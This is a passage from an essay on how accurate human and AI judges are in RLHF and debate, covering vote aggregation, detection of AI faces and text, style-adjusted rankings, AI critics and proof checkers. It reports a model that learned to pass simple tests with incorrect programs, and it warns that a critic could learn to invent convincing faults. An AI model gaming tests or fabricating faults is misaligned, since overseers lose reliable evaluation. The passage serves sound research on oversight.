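As with debate, taking a majority vote among more judges can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how accurate each judge is. A majority of 11 independent judges is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

In RLHF, taking a majority vote among raters can amplify a mistake that most of them share. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an assured wrong answer to a plain correct one. If a developer records one rater's choice per pair of answers, the reward model learns a score gap of about 0.4, which is ln(0.6/0.4). If 11 raters judge each pair and the developer records only the majority's choice, the wrong answer wins 75% of the pairs and the gap grows to about 1.1. Recording all 11 votes would keep the gap at about 0.4 and measure it more precisely, but the wrong answer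 would still score higher.

More judges therefore help only once the typical judge is better than chance.

### Training people to spot AI faces

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) taught people to look for rendering faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that meets the face oddly. During about five minutes of training, participants saw six AI faces with the faults pointed out, judged ten practice faces with feedback, and then saw the faulty examples again. The test used 80 real faces and 80 from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2.

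Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, trained people to use overall impressions of faces rather than look for faults. Their 45 participants rated about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were AI-generated but left them to work out from the examples how the six qualities differed between AI and human faces. In tests before and after training, participants saw three new faces at a time, two human and one AI-generated, and tried to pick the AI-generated one.

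| Judges | Task | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, typical people | AI faces caught, one face at a time | 31% (d′ −0.49) | 51% (d′ −0.07) |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | AI faces caught, one face at a time | 41% (d′ 0.02) | 64% (d′ 0.74) |
| Gray and colleagues, typical people | Correct choices between two faces | 42% (d′ −0.32) | 48% (d′ −0.09) |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | Correct choices between two faces | 54% (d′ 0.18) | 64% (d′ 0.58) |
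| Dawel and colleagues | Correct choices among three faces | 40% (d′ about 0.2) | 80% (d′ about 1.7) |

The last row's d′ values are rough conversions from the average percentages, since guessing among three faces gives 33%.

The untrained typical people in Gray's study did worse than chance, so the reversal isn't limited to StyleGAN2. After training, they caught 20 percentage points more AI faces. Judging by their d′ and their overall bias towards answering "real", they also called about 52% of the real faces fake, up from about 46%. Training therefore removed the reversal but left them at about chance. Only the super-recognisers ended up clearly better than chance.

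Some of the gain may have come from looking longer, because trained typical people spent about 3 seconds on each face and untrained ones 1.6. The trained and untrained groups also consisted of different people, and the trained group took the test right after training. Meike Ramon, who reviewed the study before publication, objected that without a later test the training "cannot be considered a lasting, effective intervention", according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*.

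Training people to spot faults also works only if the images contain those faults. Gray and colleagues point to experiments with morphs, photographs that blend two people's faces. Training helped people detect morphs when the researchers left in blurred hair and jawlines, but not when they removed the blurring. Fraudsters can also edit out faults or choose images with fewer of them.

Dawel's results are much stronger. All 45 people improved, and their confidence matched their accuracy only after training. A control study found that the gain did not come from taking the test twice, and a Canadian laboratory got equally strong results. The improvement is also good evidence that people had been misreading cues they could already see. Miller and colleagues had found that judges took good proportions as a sign of a real face, and labelled examples were apparently enough to correct that mistake.

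It is too early to conclude that impressions are better teaching material than faults. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, describes training that takes about an hour and includes far more labelled faces than Gray's five minutes did. Neither team gave people an hour of practice with faults. Dawel's participants also started above chance, perhaps because one AI face next to two human ones can look like the odd one out. Every set of three contained exactly one AI face, so the test can't measure how often trained people would call a real person fake.

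Dawel's participants learned that distinctive faces tend to be human, but that lesson may not transfer to other generators. Judges in Ivory's experiment found Adobe Firefly's faces slightly more distinctive than real ones, so someone who applied the lesson there would get the cue backwards. Dawel and colleagues trained and tested people only on StyleGAN3 faces, and they don't yet know how long the benefit lasts.

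Training people on other material has had mixed results. Dibia cites research in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's writing only to about 55%. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports a gain from a 30-minute session that pointed out patterns in 50 AI images and seven real ones. It also notes that earlier training had helped people catch fakes but not recognise real images as real.

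Developers could use labelled examples in RLHF by slipping answers with known errors into raters' work and telling the raters afterwards which ones they had missed. This would work for factual mistakes but not for questions of tone or tact, which have no answer key. Developers would also need to replace the examples regularly, because the model's typical errors change during training. Debate judges could practise on debates about questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues trained and selected their judges, which may be one reason theirs were the most accurate of the debate judges.

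### People who write with chatbots

Regularly using language models for writing can give people practice at recognizing AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* compared five people who regularly wrote or edited with language models to four who didn't. They read 30 magazine and newspaper articles written by humans and 30 written by GPT-4o with the same titles. The frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.2. The others caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, for a d′ of about 0.1. They were still nearly as confident as the frequent users (4.0 out of 5, against 4.4).

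The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI and assumed that people write more grammatically than models do. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse and that people make more grammatical mistakes. They had learned this without feedback from the researchers.

Only one of the first five readers did well. To test their hunch, the researchers recruited four more with a background similar to that reader's, and all four did well too, though nine people is still a tiny sample.

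A majority vote works well when judges make different mistakes, as the five frequent users did. Over 300 articles, half written by people and half by AI models, they averaged about 91% correct individually, but their majority was wrong about only one article. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been wrong about one or two. Their mistakes rarely coincided because they noticed different things. One looked at names (63% of GPT-4o's articles included an Emily or a Sarah), another at whether quotations sounded natural, and another at how the article flowed.

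To test whether a model could evade detection by these readers, the researchers paid them to list their clues, then told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid everything on the list. A majority of the five readers still judged each of the 60 articles in that batch correctly. But one reader caught none of the 30 AI articles, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. GPT-4.5's persona prompt had also called for slang.

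Those models date from 2024, and it is unclear whether frequent users would do as well with 2026 models. Joos and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they recruited ordinary LinkedIn users and had the model rework human drafts, which is a harder test. Subject expertise doesn't make up for unfamiliarity with the models. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* lists studies in which running coaches often couldn't tell whether a training plan came from an AI, and psychotherapists couldn't distinguish AI advice from an expert's. University lecturers did slightly better than chance on academic writing, recognising 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

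Writers can also edit the AI's text themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised AI drafts to match their own style and were generally positive about the method. The edited drafts were still measurably closer to AI writing than to their own unaided writing. Nobody has tested whether readers would notice.

Spotting AI text is of little direct use to a rater in RLHF, since both answers usually come from a model, or to the judge of a debate between two AI systems. Familiarity with a model's habits, such as invented quotations or confident endings that add nothing, might still help. The trained readers of fiction had a similar advantage over general readers, at least until fine-tuning removed the clichés. But someone who recognises a model's style may miss its errors, and these experiments didn't test that.

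### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Another remedy accepts the judges' votes as they are and corrects for known biases afterwards. LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' choices between two unlabelled answers. Its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry rule with extra terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k x_k)}}$$

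Each θ is a model's strength, and each x measures how far A's answer exceeds B's on one feature of style. For length, x is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Other features are the counts of headings, lists and bold text. The regression estimates the strengths and the weights γ together from all the votes. The site then ranks the models by θ alone, which amounts to predicting which model would win if both answers had the same style.

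In an invented example, model A beats model B in 62% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.49. A's answers are three times as long, so x, the difference in length divided by the total length, is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. If length has a weight of 0.8 across all the votes, it accounts for 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, of the 0.49. The remaining 0.09 corresponds to winning 52% of votes, so A is hardly better than B.

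The regression can separate length from strength because a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than its opponent's. When the site introduced the adjustment in 2024, length mattered much more than formatting. GPT-4o mini, a small model that wrote long answers, dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The weights come from observational data, so if users prefer long answers because they contain more useful information, the adjustment takes away credit those answers deserved. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by having models write explanations of different lengths for the same answer, so the added length didn't justify any extra trust. A ranking site can't control length this way for every vote.

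The adjustment also corrects only for features someone thought to measure, which leaves out an assured tone or a habit of agreeing with the user. And it can't recover information missing from the votes. If users don't notice that one answer is wrong, correcting for length may make the vote even, but it won't reveal the error.

A developer could use the same regression in a reward model, estimating the effect of length and removing it from the scores so that a model would gain nothing from padding. Training would still reward any unmeasured features that raters like. In debates, researchers could control length more simply by giving both sides the same word limit. To control for speaking order, they could have each side go first in half of the debates on every question.

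### AI systems as judges

A developer might also replace or assist the human judge with an AI system. GPT-4o was a poor judge of Turing-test transcripts, but later models are far better at recognising AI writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 by people. That is as good as Pangram, a specialised commercial detector. (One of the coauthors works for Pangram's developer and another for Google DeepMind.)

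The models did worse when AI had written or polished a text based on a person's ideas. On a smaller sample, the leading models recognised the AI prose 77% to 81% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the definition of AI prose, which included even lightly polished text. The lightest edits in one dataset changed only about 2% of the words.

AI judges' explanations should be treated with the same caution as people's. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used this argument about human ideas in AI prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. However, the model mostly mentioned the date without relying on it. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they simply ran the test again. The texts that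 prompted the argument may have been hard to judge for other reasons.

Software can also get the labels backwards. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested two older detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on human passages and on AI versions rewritten to seem human. With text from 2026 models, the detectors rated a random human passage as more human than a random AI one only 37% and 39% of the time. Both results are reliably below the 50% expected from guessing, so using an out-of-date detector can be worse than using none.

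A judge that can recognise AI text may still not judge it fairly. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) had language models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films, with one item in each pair described by a person and the other by an AI. The models chose the item with the AI description more often than people did. There is no correct answer about which description is better, so the study used people's choices as a rough standard of quality. Those choices are also biased, as the poems and medical answers suggest, but the models' stronger preference is still a reason for caution. If a developer replaces human raters with such a model, training may push the new model's writing further towards what AI systems favour.

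### AI critics that assist a human judge

A more modest use of AI is to have it point out possible errors and let a person decide. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in a summary when they saw a model's criticisms of it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, which gave the researchers an answer key. The researchers then trained an LLM critic to find such bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. Those preferences could be mistaken, but the critic also caught more of the bugs than paid reviewers did.

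The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer false bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones. Still, a rater who believes a false bug report may reject a correct answer. The physicians who used CORA made the same kind of mistake when they abandoned a correct diagnosis because a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one.

Help can also leave people less accurate when they later judge without it. MIT News describes an experiment in which a chatbot helped people recognise fake news during each session. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than at the start, though about a quarter of them felt they were getting better.

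Critics seem most useful for RLHF raters, who otherwise see two answers without any objections to either. Developers who use critics should occasionally test raters without them, or they won't notice if the raters' unaided accuracy declines. Debate already gives the judge a critic, because each side has a reason to attack the other. In both cases, if training rewards a critic for persuading people that it has found a fault, it may learn to invent convincing faults.

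### Checks that don't depend on impressions

An independent check, such as a test for a program, can replace part of the judge's work where one exists. In mathematics, an author can write a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean then verifies that every step follows from the ones before.

Such a check covers only what someone has specified. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two easy tests, and it learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests. A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. A theorem that involves a subtraction can therefore be true for a reason its author never intended. Someone still has to compare the statement with the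 original question, though that usually takes much less time than reading the proof. People also have to judge whether the theorem is new or interesting.

The main benefit for developers is that raters no longer need to guess whether an answer is correct when a test or proof can establish it. They can instead assess the formal statement, the quality of the tests, and whether the answer is useful to the person who asked. A debate can also end in a check. Irving's original proposal depends on narrowing a dispute to a question the judge can settle, and running a short calculation is more reliable than asking a person about it. The quotation checker in Khan's debates did part of this checking, but the judge still had to decide whether the quotations supported the argument.

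Much everyday writing can't be checked by running a test. Joos and colleagues found that the prompt that raised readers' ratings of LinkedIn posts the most also told the model to add an idea missing from the original. Readers couldn't verify these additions, and they rated the posts as more trustworthy and more transparent. A rater with the author's draft could have spotted the new idea by comparing the two versions, even without any skill at recognising AI.
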